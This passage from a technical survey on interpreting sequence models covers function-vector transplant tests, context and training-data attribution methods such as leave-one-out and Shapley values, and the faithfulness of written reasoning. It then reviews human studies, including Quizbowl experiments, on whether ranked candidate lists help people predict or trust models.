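| Part captured by the lens | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder apparently acts mostly by changing the part the lens captures in later layers. This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses for these questions. The method gives the lens some advantage, since it selects directions by how much they affect outputs. But it selects the "ant" direction for its tendency to produce the word "ant", and that tendency doesn't explain why the answer becomes 6.

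The swaps worked less well across a broader set of tasks, in which, for example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were most common where the original concept had been weak in the readings. In those cases, the model may use the concept in another form, as it may with small numbers.

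### Moving a whole summary to another context

A task vector requires a broader test, because it should work for questions the model has not yet received. In large language models, researchers often call it a function vector. Raj and Reddy define a function vector as a hidden state formed in one context that, when inserted into a different context, makes the model answer new questions as it would have in the original context.

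Suppose one context pairs countries with capitals and another pairs countries with currencies. If a hidden state summarizing the first context contains its rule, moving that state into the second context should make the model answer "Ankara" for Turkey and "Oslo" for Norway instead of "lira" and "krone". If the model answers "Ankara" for both, the state contains an answer but not the rule. The test therefore has to use a different question from the one present when the state was formed.

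Raj and Reddy note that researchers have consistently found function vectors in the middle layers of language models with billions of parameters. In their own small models, they also changed the keys, the vectors that attention uses to select information. These experiments showed that the summaries of the examples formed in intermediate layers control what later layers take from the context.

Gibson and colleagues ran the basic transplant test on the Markov-chain model. They took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it into the model while it processed a sequence from chain A. The model then predicted the next state according to B's transition probabilities. The current state reaches the final network separately, so the vector must supply information about the whole chain rather than one next state.

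This is much stronger evidence than a match between outputs, but it comes from a two-layer model that had learned to recognise a fixed set of chains. It doesn't show that a larger model would form a task vector for an unfamiliar chain. Gibson and colleagues' results give a reason for caution, because the same kind of model used an induction head when it generalised to new chains.

### Does a model infer a graph or copy its steps?

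Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to distinguish inference from copying in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They assigned English nouns to 16 points on a graph and generated a list of nouns by moving at random between neighbouring points. Given this list, the model had to predict the next noun. It could do this by inferring the shape of the graph, or by finding the last time the current noun appeared and copying the noun that followed it.

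The researchers used a four-by-four grid graph with 24 connections and a ring graph with 16. They made 200 pairs of contexts. In each pair, one context was a walk on the grid and the other a walk on the ring, and both walks ended at the same noun. They then replaced the hidden state at the final position of one context with the one from the other.

To measure the result, they took the average score of the noun's neighbours in the original graph and subtracted the average score of its neighbours in the receiving graph. If Δ is this difference, the effect of the transplant is

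(Δ after − Δ receiving) / (Δ original − Δ receiving)

so 0 means that the transplant had no effect and 1 means that the model's preference followed the transplanted state completely. They also measured the preference for neighbours whose connection had never appeared in the receiving context. The contexts were 1,400 tokens long.

| Layer | Effect of transplant | Preference for connections missing from the receiving context |
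|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The effect at layer 30 is not very surprising, because the model has only 32 layers and the final position's hidden state already contains most of the information that determines the next word. Replacing that state would transfer almost any prediction, whether the model had inferred it or copied it. The 0.598 at layer 16 is more informative about where the preference forms, but it doesn't distinguish inference from copying either.

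Kowalyshyn and colleagues see the last column as evidence against simple copying, since the model came to prefer connections that the receiving context did not contain. But the transplanted state formed in the other context, where a walk of this length would normally cross each connection dozens of times. An induction head could have copied the neighbours there, and the transplant would then have carried them over. A more decisive test would remove one connection from that original walk too. The model might still expect the missing neighbour if it had inferred the grid, but not if it had only copied steps it had seen.

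Their steering experiment avoids part of this problem. They averaged the difference between hidden states from grid and ring contexts, then added the resulting vector to new ring contexts. At the greatest strength, it produced 45 percent of the full change in preference. A random vector of the same length produced 2 percent, and a vector calculated after shuffling the grid and ring labels about −1 percent. The same vector worked for different current nouns, so it cannot just contain one copied neighbour. It might still encode a general preference for nouns near the centre of the grid, which a random walk visits more often. It also had much less effect on specific connections that the context had not shown.

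The evidence from the layout of the hidden states is mixed. When contexts contained equal amounts of both walks, plots of the average state for each noun showed the grid and the ring in separate directions. The researchers argue that copying would have blended them. However, their measure of the distance between neighbouring nouns, which should fall if the model brings neighbours closer together, rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones. The rise is hard to interpret because the reported uncertainty is 0.076, but it does not support the claim that the graph became clearer in the hidden states.

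The paper concludes that the model probably uses both inferred structure and copying. Its behavioural analysis, which extends the belief-dynamics formula to competing graphs, also supports this conclusion. The hypothesis is reasonable, and the interventions show that late hidden states control the preference between graphs. However, they provide less support for the claim that the model inferred either graph as a whole.

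### A causal test for the drug model

Changing the input to SynerGPT's retrieval head will almost certainly change which drug ranks first, because the head's output is a linear function of that input. This test therefore cannot establish whether the inferred structure helps predict synergy. A separate classifier makes those predictions, so the test has to be done on that classifier.

Researchers would first freeze the classifier and train a new linear head to predict each drug's MegaMolBART vector from the hidden state at the placeholder. For a control task, they could assign each training drug the vector of another randomly chosen drug. If the head learned these false vectors almost as well as the real ones, its success with training drugs would mostly show that it could memorise drug-vector pairs. Held-out drugs are a better check because memorised pairs should not help the head predict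 their vectors.

Even if the new head succeeded on held-out drugs, the classifier might still represent only tendencies in how drugs combine, as suggested earlier. The head could have learned which structures usually go with those tendencies, without the classifier representing any chemistry.

The next step would be to swap one drug for another and observe the synergy prediction. Take a context about drug A and a context about drug B that end with the same partner drug and cell line. Researchers cannot simply exchange the part of the state that the head reads, because a linear map from 256 numbers to 512 can read every direction in the state. They could instead make the smallest change that moves the head's prediction as close as possible to the desired shift from A to B:

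δ = W⁺(g_B − g_A)

Here W is the head's matrix, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and g_A and g_B are the two drugs' vectors. Suppose the classifier gives a synergy score of 0.80 with A's context and 0.30 with B's. If adding δ lowers the first score to 0.45, the swap has produced (0.45 − 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.80), or 70 percent, of the full change.

A convincing result would need to satisfy several conditions:

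- The effect should be much larger than that of a random change of the same size.
- It should hold for many pairs of held-out drugs, partners and cell lines, including combinations that do not appear in either context.
- Predictions should rise for the partners with which B is more synergistic and fall for those with which it is less so. A uniform rise or fall could come from a general tendency toward synergy.
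- Swaps toward two drugs with similar overall rates of synergy but different structures should have different effects, each matching the classifier's predictions for that drug.

A failed swap would be harder to interpret. The classifier makes its prediction at the cell line, a later position that can also take information directly from the earlier tuples, so it might recover drug A from the context even after the researchers changed the placeholder. Repeating the swap at every placeholder in the input would remove one source of this information, but the labels of A's results would still be available. The researchers could also transplant the complete hidden state at the cell line. If that changed the prediction and δ did not, the classifier would be using information about the drug in a form other than the structure the head had learned to read.

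## Comparison with other ways of explaining a sequence model

Candidate retrieval mainly shows what a model has inferred, while other methods focus on which inputs were responsible or how the model computed its answer. We can compare them on a single case, in which a model like SynerGPT's retrieval version receives 20 synergy results for an unknown drug and ranks adavosertib first in the pool.

### Dividing the credit between examples

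Feature attribution divides responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. Here the parts are the 20 context examples, and the researcher has to choose which number's change to divide among them. An obvious choice is the cosine between the model's prediction and adavosertib's vector. *llmSHAP* (2025) suggests a similar measure for language models, the cosine between the embedding of the output from part of a prompt and the embedding of the output from the whole prompt.

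Let v(S) be this number when the context contains the set of examples S. There are several ways to divide its total change:

- The growth curve credits each example with the change in v when the researcher adds it, in whatever order the examples come.
- Leave-one-out credits each example with the drop in v when the researcher removes only that example from the full context.
- The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages an example's growth-curve credit over every possible order.

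For example i, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [ v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ) ]

where π runs over the n! orders and Sᵢ is the set of examples that come before i in that order.

These methods can disagree completely, even with two examples. Let v be 1 if the model identifies the drug and 0 if it doesn't. The table covers the case where the model needs both A and B to identify the drug and the case where one of them is enough.

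| Case | Example | Growth curve, A before B | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both needed | B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the model needs both, the growth curve gives all the credit to whichever came last, and leave-one-out gives full credit to each, a total of 2 for a change of 1. When either is enough, the curve credits whichever came first and leave-one-out credits neither. Shapley values always add up to the total change, but they are the same in both cases, so they hide whether the examples complete or repeat each other. The interaction

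I = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

reveals the difference. It is 1 when the model needs both examples, −1 when either is enough and 0 when their effects simply add.

Some interactions come only from the choice of v. In the earlier coin example, each flip that fits the pattern adds 0.69 to the log odds regardless of order, so all the methods agree if v is the log odds. If v is the probability of the pattern, the growth curve gives the four flips 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.17, leave-one-out gives each 0.17, and Shapley gives each 0.13. If v records only whether the pattern ranks first, the curve gives the fourth flip all the credit, so scores are safer than ranks for attribution.

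The researcher can also let v be adavosertib's cosine minus the runner-up's. An example that raises both cosines equally, perhaps because it suggests a cancer drug of some kind, then gets no credit. Combining retrieval and attribution in this way shows which results favoured adavosertib over the runner-up, which is more useful than what either method shows alone. The combination still explains only the retrieval model, not the synergy classifier.

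### What attribution costs

SynerGPT's retrieval model makes a prediction at every placeholder, so one run gives a complete growth curve. The question changes slightly from one placeholder to the next, and keeping it fixed would take 21 runs, the same number as leave-one-out. Exact Shapley values would require running the model on all 1,048,576 subsets of the 20 examples, even if the order of the examples had no effect on the model.

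Researchers therefore usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. They add the texts one at a time in many random orders and average each text's effect, as *TracLLM* (2025) describes. This is the same as averaging the steps of many growth curves, so anyone who has shuffled the examples to check a curve already has data for estimating the values. When the model needs both examples, each example scores 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, so the standard error is 0.18 with eight orders and 0.05 with 100.

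With thousands of context pieces, even leave-one-out becomes expensive. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values together. They compute the gradient of the output with respect to a weight on each token, then measure how that gradient changes in random directions. The number of runs needed for an error of ε grows as

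√(log(1/ε)) / ε

and does not depend on the length of the context. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee requires the model's output to be "stable", which means that the higher-order terms of its Taylor expansion shrink quickly. Experiments on the small model Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 215 runs, before accounting for an unknown constant. The method therefore wouldn't reduce the number of runs for 20 drug results, but could reduce it greatly for a long document.

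### Good examples that made a poor set

SynerGPT provides evidence that interactions matter in practice. Edwards and colleagues drew ordinary contexts for the held-out drugs, recorded the synergy classifier's error on each validation question, and assigned that error to every example in the context. After 351 passes through the validation data, they chose the 20 examples with the lowest average error for each drug.

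These examples gave a ROC-AUC of 75.4, compared with 79.2 for ordinary selection. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because each example would have appeared in about 7,000 contexts. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the examples interact in complex ways, and suggest that a good context may need diversity. The drop was much smaller for unknown cell lines, from 85.2 to 84.9.

Repetition alone could produce such a result. Suppose examples A and A′ contain the same information, so including either or both raises the score by 0.6, while example B always adds 0.25. Picking the two examples that do best alone gives A and A′, which raise the score by 0.6, although A and B would raise it by 0.85. The Shapley values of A, A′ and B are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, so picking the top two by Shapley value also gives A and A′. An attribution score measures an example's contribution to particular contexts, and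 a high score does not guarantee that the example belongs in the best set.

Another possible explanation is that Edwards and colleagues selected for low absolute error but reported ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If most combinations are not synergistic, an example that pushes every score down could reduce the average error without improving the order. Measuring interactions directly would show which explanation is right. For 20 examples, removing each one and each of the 190 pairs takes 211 runs, including the one with the full context. This takes little compute for a model with about 23 million weights.

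### Tests against known causes

To check an attribution method, researchers need cases where they already know which input was responsible. In one of the tests in *TokenShapley* (2025), the model has to recall the value for one key from a list of randomly generated key-value pairs. The pairs are random, so the model can't have learned them in training, and the right source is clear. But a single pair contains the whole answer, so the test can't measure how well a method handles interactions between inputs.

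In *TICDA*, Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026) instead corrupted the labels of 20 percent of the context examples in 38 datasets and tested whether attribution scores could find the errors. The models they used learn from labelled rows of a table, much as SynerGPT learns from labelled drug combinations. The figures below are ROC-AUC scores, for which guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | TabDPT | TabICL |
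|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Shapley, estimated from eight orders | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| DETAIL | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| TICDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |

DETAIL and TICDA both fit a simple regression to the model's hidden states and calculate each example's effect on the regression. They took under three seconds on average, while leave-one-out and the Shapley estimate took at least hundreds of times longer. TICDA's speed depends on assuming that removing one example leaves the hidden states of the others unchanged. This assumption is reasonable with 4,096 examples, where those hidden states changed by about 0.5 percent, but would be much riskier with 20.

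The paper defines faithfulness as agreement with leave-one-out. On TabICL, TICDA's rank correlation with leave-one-out was only 0.67, yet it found the corrupted labels better than leave-one-out did. Agreeing with leave-one-out is evidently not the same as finding errors. The rankings also helped other models. Removing the 20 percent of examples that TabICL ranked lowest raised one such model's balanced accuracy from 59.0 to 65.0, while random removal lowered it to 58.3. A wrong label harms almost any model, so finding one may reveal more about the dataset than about how a particular model used the data.

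A low score can also mean that the model already knew what an example contained. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three language models on cybersecurity documents. They then asked questions with six passages as context, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from other documents. They used the scores from four attribution methods to predict which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. The best result was 52 percent correct, against 50 percent for random guessing.

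These methods measure the effect of removing text and were not designed to identify where knowledge came from. If a model can answer without a passage, the passage correctly gets a low score, but that doesn't prove it was irrelevant. Scores for SynerGPT's training drugs could be misread in the same way. If four results are enough for the model to recognise a drug it has memorised, the other sixteen may get scores near zero, even if each would have been informative on its own.

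Trinh and colleagues also found that passages can be sufficient without being necessary. With the largest model, the three passages that *TracLLM* ranked highest produced the full gain in accuracy from the context by themselves, but removing them eliminated only 44 percent of that gain. The remaining passages presumably supplied much of the same information.

### A growth curve against leave-one-out

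*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compares these two kinds of credit, using records of AI agents calling tools. For one action in each record, annotators marked the earlier component, such as an instruction or a tool's output, that was its main cause. The researchers measured how the action's probability changed when they added the components one at a time in order, and when they removed each one from the full record. The table shows how often the marked cause got the highest score.

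| Action to explain | Records | Adding in order | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

Leave-one-out was better overall, but adding in order was clearly better for ordinary tasks. The gap on ordinary tasks is even wider without 117 very easy records that both methods always got right. On the remaining records, adding in order was right 47 percent of the time and leave-one-out 12 percent.

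The refusals show how a growth curve can credit the wrong component. When the cause came immediately before the refusal, adding components in order ranked it first in only 18 percent of cases. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.554, though, so at least seven in ten of the misses must have ranked the cause second. The component ranked above it may have been an early one that made any sensible reply more likely. SynerGPT's first example could get too much credit for a similar reason, because the model's training gave no weight to predictions made without examples.

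The marked causes are judgements that a language model helped make and people reviewed, so a method that disagrees with them may still describe the model correctly.

None of these comparisons includes candidate retrieval. A fair test could use artificial drugs, with the researcher choosing which two results together identify each one. Retrieval should rank the right drug first only when the context contains both results, while attribution should identify those two results. The researcher would score the methods separately, because identifying the drug and identifying the evidence are different tasks.

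### Gradients and attention maps

A gradient map shows how sensitive adavosertib's score is to a small change in each input vector. It requires access to the weights but only one backward pass. Its main weakness is that the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of removing an example. If the score is 1 − (1 − w)², where w is the strength of one example from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the gradient at w = 1 is zero, even though removing the example would lower the score from 1 to 0.

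Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one. Here the average is 1, which is correct. But the path includes inputs that never occur in training, such as a vector halfway between "synergistic" and "not synergistic", and the result depends on the reference. In Benihaddadene and colleagues' experiments with TabDPT, where the reference replaced an example with padding, integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.20 with leave-one-out and scored 0.60 at finding corrupted labels.

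An attention map shows how much weight each position in the input gives to the others when taking information from them. SynerGPT has 12 layers with four attention heads each, so it produces 48 maps per input, and a researcher who shows only one has to justify the choice. With 20 results and a question, the input has 83 positions, and the maps contain about 167,000 weights in total.

A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect, because attention multiplies each weight by a vector. A weight of 0.8 on the vector (0.1, 0) contributes (0.08, 0), while a weight of 0.2 on (3, 0) contributes (0.6, 0). After the first layer, a position also contains information from earlier positions, so strong attention to dactolisib's position might transmit something about a different drug. Attention maps show possible routes for information, but researchers still have to change the inputs or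 hidden states to learn which routes matter.

### Training examples and prototypes

Attribution can also extend to the training data. For the unknown drug, it would return the training results that most affected the model's response. An exact answer requires retraining the model without each result. One training run of the retrieval model took six to seven hours, so repeating it for all 145,766 training results, one run after another, would take about 108 years. Influence functions estimate the effect from gradients instead:

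influence of i on q = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

Here L is the loss, q is the question, i is a training result, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula estimates how the loss on the question would change if the training result counted slightly more in training. This helps explain where the model got its ability to use synergy results, but not what it inferred from these 20. The formula also can't be applied directly to context examples, because they never change the model's weights, so TICDA fits its regression instead.

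A prototype explanation justifies a prediction by pointing to the similar known cases that determined it. Candidate retrieval also reports similar cases, such as "the unknown drug resembles adavosertib", but they don't determine the model's prediction. Deleting adavosertib from the retrieval pool changes the ranked list but not the prediction.

A nearest-neighbour model predicts synergy from the most similar results on record, so the list of those results explains its answer, although someone still has to justify the measure of similarity. Edwards and colleagues tested models of this kind with 20 neighbours for unknown drugs and 10 for unknown cell lines. For unknown drugs, the best version scored 70.0 and SynerGPT scored 77.7. For unknown cell lines, the scores were 82.1 and 83.8. Choosing the more transparent model would therefore lower the score by nearly eight points in the first task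 and less than two in the second. Prototypical networks, which compare a case with the average of each class, scored only 54.5 on unknown drugs.

### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how the model computed its prediction. They identify components such as attention heads or directions in the hidden states, work out how these affect one another, and test their explanation by changing the components. For the unknown drug, they might find that some heads collect the labels for each partner drug, a middle layer represents "synergistic with drugs that damage DNA", and later layers turn this into a vector near adavosertib's.

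Gibson and colleagues' explanation of the two-layer Markov-chain model, which they confirmed with transplant tests, is a small example of such an account. SynerGPT has six times as many layers, and nobody knows in advance which rules connect synergy with structure.

Attention heads can duplicate each other, just as pieces of evidence in the context can. Removing SynerGPT's 48 heads one at a time takes 48 runs, but if two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing and both will seem unimportant. Testing every pair takes another 1,128 runs, and even that would miss three heads that all do the same job.

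In large models, researchers often replace part of the network with a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret, then trace the computation through the substitute. Anything the substitute fails to reproduce remains unexplained, and it may reach the same output through a different computation from the original. Checking the traced circuit is difficult because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary trained model. Researchers can instead test the tracing method on a network whose weights were written by hand to follow a known algorithm, and see whether the method recovers that algorithm. Success would be encouraging, but trained networks may be much less orderly than handwritten ones.

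Retrieval can make tracing a circuit more manageable by reducing the number of places to search. If adavosertib first moves ahead after the seventh example, researchers can compare the components' activity just before and after that example. The growth curve can't identify the circuit itself.

### The model's own written reasoning

SynerGPT outputs only a label or a vector. A language model given the same 20 results as text could also write an explanation, such as "The unknown drug works well with drugs that damage DNA, so it may prevent cells from repairing the damage." Such an explanation seems to answer all three questions, requires no access to the weights and is easy to read. But this method also makes it easiest to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, because a model can write a convincing argument that had no part in producing its answer.

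Researchers can test claims in the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning cites the result with dactolisib, they can reverse that label and see whether the answer changes. They can also add a note that a colleague suspects adavosertib. If the model then switches to adavosertib but its reasoning never mentions the note, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. Passing these tests shows only that the reasoning avoided those particular failures.

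Another approach is to score the candidate answers after each step of reasoning, which gives a growth curve for the model's own text. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the probability of the correct option after each step as vision-language models reasoned about multiple-choice questions. The questions were about pictures in which one detail contradicts common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom.

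The failures typically followed one of two patterns. In over 70 percent of cases, the model favoured a wrong option from the start and became more confident in it. In the rest, it initially favoured the right option, then switched abruptly after writing something false about the picture. Reasoning before answering reduced the accuracy of most of the models tested. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, accuracy fell from 39.4 to 33.4 percent.

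When the answer is settled before the reasoning begins, the text may be justifying a decision the model has already made. But this pattern doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, since a model could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence both before and after writing out its reasoning. The late switches suggest that the text sometimes affects the answer. One could test this by replacing the false sentence with a true one and continuing from there, because the right option should recover if the false sentence caused the switch.

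The same procedure would work for drugs. After each sentence of a language model's reasoning, a researcher could calculate the probability of every drug name in the pool. If adavosertib already had the highest probability before the first sentence, the researcher would have more reason to doubt the written argument than if the drug took the lead at the first mention of DNA repair. Yin and colleagues also included the option "The correct answer is not listed" in every multiple-choice question, and a similar option would be useful in a pool of drugs.

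### The methods side by side

The table applies each method to the unknown drug with 20 synergy results.

| Method | What it returns | Question it addresses | Access and cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate retrieval | Nearest drugs after each result | What the model inferred | Predictions and a pool; 1 to 21 runs | Returns a drug even if none is right |
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing each result | Which examples mattered | Outputs; 21 runs | Gives repeated evidence no credit |
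| Shapley values | Average effect over many orders | Which examples mattered | Outputs; often 100 runs or more | Hides whether results repeat or complete each other |
| Gradient map | Sensitivity to each input | Which examples mattered | Weights; one backward pass | Small changes may not predict removal |
| Attention map | Weights between positions | Part of how it computed the answer | Attention weights; one run | A large weight can have little effect |
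| Training-data attribution | Influential training results | Where its ability came from | Weights and training data; high cost | Relies on approximations |
| Prototype model | Similar known cases | What it inferred and how | A model built for the purpose | May predict less accurately |
| Circuit tracing | Components and their connections | How it computed the answer | Weights; many experiments | Leaves part of the computation unexplained |
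| Written reasoning | An argument in words | Appears to address all three | A model that writes; one run | May be plausible but unfaithful |

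## Whether seeing the candidates helps people

A list of candidates could improve people's performance on a task, help them predict what the model will do, or help them judge when to trust it. A person can gain one of these benefits without the others. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Someone who copies every answer also scores 80, even if they couldn't have predicted any of the answers and can't tell which 20 are wrong. If someone accepts 72 of the 80 right answers (90 percent) but only 5 of the 20 wrong ones (25 percent), their trust is warranted, at least to a degree.

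The closest tests of whether candidate lists help people use Quizbowl, a trivia game. A moderator reads each question word by word, starting with the most obscure clues, and a player can interrupt, or "buzz", at any point to answer. Players gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for interrupting with a wrong one.

### Opponents who could see the ranking

Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Humans and Computers Working Together to Measure Machine Learning Interpretability*, describes an exhibition match between his group's computer and four former champions of the quiz show Jeopardy. The computer took an early lead, but the organisers were projecting its ranked candidates and their scores for everyone to see. The champions learned to read the scores, which were dot products, and to answer just before the computer did. The computer did much better in a later match against Ken Jennings, who holds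 the record for consecutive Jeopardy wins and could not see the display.

The champions had to predict when the computer would buzz so they could answer just in time. They presumably did this by watching for one candidate to pull ahead. This is an informal case of people using a ranked list to predict a model's behavior. But the list also showed them possible answers, which may explain some of their success. The two matches also had different opponents, and nobody recorded the champions' predictions. Boyd-Graber concludes that such lists effectively communicate what the system is "thinking", but not why it gives an answer.

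### Guesses, highlights and evidence

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, made the computer a teammate and measured how different displays affected players. They collected 160 new questions, so that nobody could have seen them before. The computer updated its output every four words, and the player decided when to buzz and what to answer. The screen could show:

- the computer's ten best guesses with their scores
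- highlights on the words in the question that mattered most for the top guess
- evidence, meaning passages from the training data that supported the top guess.

Each display could be on or off, which gave eight combinations. The researchers picked a combination at random for each question, favouring those the player had seen least. They recruited 40 experts from an online forum, who competed against each other, and 40 novices from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who played alone. After removing people who answered very few questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

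This resembles candidate retrieval because the player sees the ranking change as evidence accumulates, though the evidence is words rather than context examples. But the model was very different, a linear search system that scored stored documents by the words they shared with the question and answered with the label of the best match. Its ranked guesses were faithful by construction because it used the ranking to choose its answer, whereas SynerGPT doesn't use its nearest molecules to make its prediction. So if people struggle with the Quizbowl list, it can't be because the list misrepresents the model.

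The researchers estimated the effect of each display with a regression that also accounted for the player and the question. Highlights helped experts most, and evidence helped novices most. Showing both helped experts further but gave novices no extra gain.

Novices were less accurate with guesses and evidence together than the sum of the two separate effects would predict. For example, if guesses alone added 3 points and evidence alone added 5, the two together might add 6 points instead of 8, which would still beat either display alone. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that too much information distracted the players. Overlap between the displays may also be a reason. In their example, the heading of the evidence panel already contains the top guess, so the list of guesses adds only the scores and the less likely guesses.

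The novice estimates are also rather uncertain, because the regression had separate terms for 30 players, 160 questions and eight combinations but only 600 answers to estimate them from.

Without help, novices buzzed much later than experts. With the displays on, novices buzzed at about the same point as experts but were less accurate, and many of their early buzzes were on wrong guesses. The paper concludes that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts were better at ignoring its bad suggestions.

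Incentives are another possible explanation. Novices had to answer at least 20 questions and finish with a positive score. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost five, so being right slightly more than a third of the time was enough. A novice who wanted to finish quickly could therefore reasonably have accepted doubtful guesses. The experts were competing, which rewarded speed in a different way, so comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

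Two questions show how evidence affected experts. On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the evidence answered correctly before the question was half over, while the earliest correct answer without it came 72 percent of the way through. On a question about Copernicus, three experts rejected the computer's correct guess. The retrieved passage supported the guess but contained a confusing "not", stating that the preface to Copernicus's book was not by him.

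### Choosing what to show

A list of guesses can improve people's scores just by supplying the answer. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) studied deception detection and found that showing people the model's prediction raised their accuracy from about 51 to 61.9 percent, while explanations alone helped only slightly. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) also found that predictions improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations made no significant difference.

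In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) therefore showed the top guess in every condition. They replaced the search system with a neural model based on BERT and used a program to choose which explanations each player saw for each question. The program chose from 20 combinations of highlights, evidence, a list of the five best guesses with confidence scores, and an "autopilot" that recommended when to buzz. It learned from the player's results, balancing combinations that had worked well against ones it had tried less.

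The researchers tested this with 20 experts on 144 questions and 20 crowdworkers on 60. They scored each correct answer by how much it would improve the chance of beating an opponent, so an answer halfway through the question earned 0.3 and one at the end earned 0.05. Experts with selective explanations did better than experts who always saw everything, and better than the computer alone. Crowdworkers with selective explanations did about as well as the computer alone and only slightly better than those who saw everything. The five conditions averaged only four crowdworkers each, so that small gap could easily reflect differences in skill.

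For experts, the program at first favoured the list of guesses, perhaps because it was the easiest display to read. After about 60 questions, it favoured highlights on the question, then evidence, then the list, which is the order the researchers drew from their 2019 results. A ranked list may be most useful to people who are new to a system, but the program's early choice is weak evidence for this because it was still learning during those first 60 questions.

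Players who saw only the autopilot's advice scored lower than they would have by always following it. Feng and Boyd-Graber take this as a sign that people did not follow the computer blindly. It also means that overruling the computer lowered their scores on balance.

### Nearest examples against heat maps

Researchers have also compared retrieved examples with heat maps for image classifiers. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special training to judge whether a classifier's label for an image was right. Everyone saw the label and its confidence score, and most groups also saw an explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements for everyday categories (ImageNet) and for dog breeds.

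| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Heat map from GradCAM, a common method | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

The nearest images worked best on ImageNet but significantly hurt performance on dog breeds. All three came from the class the model had predicted, so when the model mistook one breed for another, the user would see three similar dogs of the wrong breed and none of the right one. This may have made the mistake look convincing. *PCNN* (2023) tests a remedy closer to candidate retrieval. It shows one nearest image from each of several top-ranked classes, instead of five from the top class, and reports that its explanations improve people's accuracy.

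The heat map made without using the classifier came from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture. Users did about as well with it as with GradCAM, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that users' performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

On dogs, every group also scored lower than it would have by rejecting every label. Two-thirds of the images in the study had wrong labels, so that strategy would have been right about 67 percent of the time.

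### Predicting the model's answers

Judging whether a model is right is different from predicting what it will answer, because people can often judge an answer from their own knowledge. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested prediction with 280 crowdworkers and a model that answers questions about images. In one task, people guessed the model's exact answer for 50 practice images and then 50 test images.

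People who saw the model's answer after each practice guess got 51.11 percent right in the test, compared with 21.27 percent for those who didn't. Always choosing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.43 percent, so learning those common answers could account for about a third of the gain. The rest suggests that people also learned how the model responded to different images. For example, they noticed that it answered "What time is it?" with phrases like "daytime" instead of clock times.

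Heat maps did not significantly improve people's predictions. Neither did a chart of the model's confidence in its five best answers, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues hid the names of those answers because showing them would have revealed the solution. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether lists of named candidates help.

In Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues' *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), people predicted more accurately whether a classifier would label an image correctly when they also saw its nearest neighbours, the images closest to it in the classifier's feature space. There were signs that the neighbours also influenced people's own view of what the image showed. Seeing them could therefore help someone predict a classifier's mistakes but make it harder to recognise them as mistakes.

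An average can also hide how poorly people predict a model's errors. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people correctly predicted the classifier's output for 79.4 percent of the images in which it correctly found the object, but for only 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of the objects it missed.

A test of candidate retrieval could use practice and test rounds in the same way. Chemists would practise on some contexts, then predict which drug the model would rank first for new ones without seeing a list. During practice, one group would see only the top drug after the last example, another would see the leading candidates after every example, and a third would see lists from unrelated contexts. If the second group predicted best, the lists would have taught them something about the model. The third group would show whether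 any list of drugs has the same effect, as the heat map that ignored the classifier did for images.

### An image-guessing game

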